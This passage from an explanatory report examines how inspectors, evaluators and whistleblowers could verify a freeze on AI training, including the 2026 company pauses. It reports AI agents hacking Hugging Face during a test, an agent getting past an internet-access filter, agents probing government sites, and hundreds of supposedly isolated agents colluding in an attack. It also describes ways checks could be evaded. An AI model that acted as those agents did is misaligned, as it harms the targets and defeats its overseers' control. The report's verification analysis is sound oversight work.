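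They would not have to examine every chip. If a fraction f of the chips took part in a secret run, and the inspector picks n chips at random, the chance of picking at least one that took part is

1 − (1 − f)^n

Suppose 10,000 of a company's 100,000 chips were used for a secret training run. An inspector who checks 44 chips has a 99% chance of including at least one that was used. If only 1,000 were used, the inspector would need to check about 460 for the same chance. The calculation assumes that the inspector chooses the sample, that every chip used in the run still has a trace of it, and that the company has declared all its chips.

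This method needs more access than any journalist or campaign group will get. Someone has to install trustworthy software on the chips, and the developer has to reveal enough about its training to explain the traces. Shavit designed the scheme to keep models and data confidential, but a company would still have to trust the design. Chips sold before the scheme began might need new software or constant supervision.

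### Sensors and workload classification

An inspector could also leave measuring devices behind. *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, by Baker and colleagues, concludes that states could eventually rely on six largely independent layers of verification. One is security features built into the chips. Two use separate devices attached to the chips, such as taps that record network traffic and sensors that measure power. The other three depend on people, for example through whistleblower programmes. A cheat would have to defeat all six. If each layer missed half of all breaches, and their failures were unrelated, together they would miss fewer than 2%.

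Power use can reveal a large training run because thousands of chips calculate at the same time and then exchange results, using much less electricity during the exchange. *Power Stabilization for AI Training Datacenters* (Choukse et al., 2025), a paper by engineers at Microsoft, OpenAI and Nvidia, describes how this makes a site's power demand swing up and down. The engineers want to smooth out the swings, which can damage equipment on the grid. So the swings that a power sensor would detect may disappear at an honest site for good engineering reasons.

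An observer outside the site can learn much less. In 2024 Bloomberg used sensor readings from American homes to argue that those near data centres were more likely to have distorted power. At least one utility disputed this. Even if Bloomberg was right, distorted power in a home can't show which company's computers caused it, let alone whether they were training a model.

Workload classification means working out what kind of task a group of chips is doing without reading its code or data. Software analyses how busy the chips are, how much memory and power they use, and how much traffic passes between them. Training usually keeps many chips working in sync for weeks. Answering users' questions needs smaller groups of chips, and demand rises and falls with the time of day. Cloud companies already collect much of this information to run their business, so a regulator could ask them for it,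 but an outsider would have to persuade them to share it.

Researchers have shown that machines can learn to recognise such patterns. In *The MIT Supercloud Workload Classification Challenge*, Tang and colleagues (2022) published measurements from thousands of labelled jobs on a university supercomputer so that others could try to identify the type of model from the measurements alone. But the people who ran those jobs had no reason to disguise them, as a developer facing prison for unlicensed training would. A checker can therefore expect accuracy no better than the software achieves on ordinary users' jobs, and somebody would have to test it against people who were trying to fool it.

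Training has also become harder to distinguish from use. In reinforcement learning (RL), a model attempts many tasks, and training strengthens whatever behaviour earned a high score. Most of the computing goes into the attempts, which look much like answering customers' questions. A classifier built to recognise older kinds of training could easily miss RL, the kind that companies paused in 2026.

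### Limits on the links between chips

Another approach is to make large training runs impractical instead of trying to detect them. The RAND report *Hardware-Enabled Governance Mechanisms* (Kulp et al., 2024) discusses a "fixed set" design, in which a chip can exchange data at high speed only with a small group of chips chosen in advance. The group could still run a finished model for customers, because questions and answers are short, but training on thousands of chips needs far more traffic.

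Suppose a model has a trillion internal numbers, each stored in two bytes. Sharing one full update means sending two terabytes, which takes 1,600 seconds, or about 27 minutes, over a link of 10 gigabits a second. If training needed 100,000 updates, the transfers alone would take about five years.

The limit would have to be part of the hardware, so it wouldn't apply to chips that companies already own unless someone controlled their cables. An outsider could read the published specification and might buy a chip to test, but couldn't confirm that every chip in a data centre matched it. Spreading training across several sites would weaken this limit and most of the other checks, because each site would do less of the work and exchange less data.

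### Whistleblowers

Employees are the only source in this group that outsiders can use without an agreement. A large training run takes engineers, data specialists and managers. Many of them would know that a freeze was in force, and some would probably object to breaking it. The Los Angeles Times reported that the Sanders-Casar bill was endorsed by current employees of AI companies, including Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a safety researcher at OpenAI, and Swante Scholz, a software engineer at Google DeepMind.

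If 50 people knew of a secret run, and each had an independent 2% chance of reporting it within a year, the chance of at least one report would be 1 − 0.98^50, or about 64%. With 200 people it would be 98%. Both figures are probably too high, because colleagues' decisions to report are not independent. They have the same employer and lawyers, often own valuable shares in the company, and may all believe the same explanation of why the run is lawful.

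Legal protection could make employees more likely to report a breach. California protects certain employees of large AI developers who report catastrophic dangers or violations of the state's AI safety law. Someone who reported an unlicensed but apparently harmless training run might not qualify, so a freeze should explicitly protect people who report a breach. A journalist would still want a document, such as a dated schedule showing which chips the run used, because an employee may mistake permitted work for a breach.

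### The company pauses of 2026

In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic announced that they had paused some of their training. No government had ordered them to, and there were no licences to check. But outsiders still had the difficulty of judging whether a company had stopped, as they would under a freeze.

The pauses followed a July incident in which OpenAI's AI agents hacked another technology company, Hugging Face, during a test. On 18 August OpenAI announced that it had paused "deployment-focused" RL training of its latest models for two weeks, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) says that the company kept its largest planned RL run on hold until 28 August. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), posted on 31 August, Anthropic wrote that it had halted cyber evaluations by outside parties and paused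 its higher-risk RL environments (the simulated tasks on which its models practise) for several weeks.

Outsiders could confirm that the companies had made these statements, and when, but not that the training had stopped. Both companies continued to serve customers, so their data centres stayed busy, and chips taken off one job could start on another the same day. Neither announcement covered all training, so even proof that OpenAI was training a model on 20 August would not have shown that it had broken its word. The model might have been an older one, or the training of another kind.

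New products were poor evidence too. OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, six days after the hold on its largest run ended. That timing did not show that the hold was a sham, because the hold applied to a future run and Astra had existed in some form since at least early August, when OpenAI warned of its hacking abilities.

By 25 September, OpenAI had announced a broader pause covering "all other training, evaluation, and inference with tool-use (defined broadly)" for its most capable models, according to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). Inference means running a finished model, and tool use means letting it operate things like a web browser. The phrase "with tool-use" may apply to all three activities or only to inference. If it applies to all three, OpenAI could have gone on training its best models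 on plain text, even though newspapers reported a pause in training. An outsider would have to settle which meaning is right before looking for a breach.

Even the reason for the pause was unclear from outside. The Press Trust of India traced it to 20 September, when an agent in a training run got past a filter on internet access and queried an outside chatbot. The Associated Press' *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites* (2026) connected it with incidents over the summer. Outsiders also could not have identified the end of the pause themselves, since OpenAI said it would resume when it was confident that it had more safeguards, and only OpenAI could say when that was.

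A few days later, Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026) reported that the company had dropped its plan to release GPT-6.1 Astra to the public in October. Withholding a release is much easier to check, since a public release is visible. It is also a different promise, because a company can keep training a model it has decided not to release.

### Embedded evaluators

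On 12 September Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, published an essay calling for slower progress in AI, and the leaders of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI agreed with him, according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?*. He proposed, among other things, that independent evaluators work inside AI companies. Anthropic committed to this, and Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same, according to ANI's *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development* (2026).

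An evaluator inside the company, given access to the right records, could answer most of the questions that the pauses left open. The most useful records are probably those of the job scheduler, the software that assigns chips to tasks. A company with 100,000 chips has 72 million chip-hours available in 30 days. Suppose the evaluator adds up every job on the schedule and can account for only 60 million. At 10^15 operations a second per chip and 40% utilisation, the missing 12 million chip-hours could have supplied about 1.7 × 10^25 operations, which exceeds the EU's limit of 10^25 but not New York's 10^26. The chips may have been broken or idle, so the evaluator would next compare the missing hours with repair logs and electricity readings.

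An investigation of the Hugging Face attack by METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, shows how much more an outsider can learn with access. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), METR reported that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 had joined the attack. Nobody could have learned this from satellite images or electricity bills. But METR was reconstructing an incident already known to have happened. Confirming that a company has trained nothing forbidden is harder, because the evaluator has to see every cluster the company owns or rents, including any it might want to hide.

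Like the forest monitors in Congo and Cambodia, an invited evaluator would depend on its host for access and perhaps for permission to publish. At a minimum, it should be able to state publicly each month whether it saw all the records it asked for, so that outsiders would notice if it went silent or suddenly left.

A law could reduce this dependence. Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced the Frontier Act in July. According to WLRN, it would have a new under secretary of commerce license independent organisations to assess AI companies, and would let the commerce secretary suspend development that posed an "imminent catastrophic risk". A company could not easily dismiss an assessor whom the law required it to admit. But the government would decide who could be an assessor, which is a weakness if officials are under suspicion.
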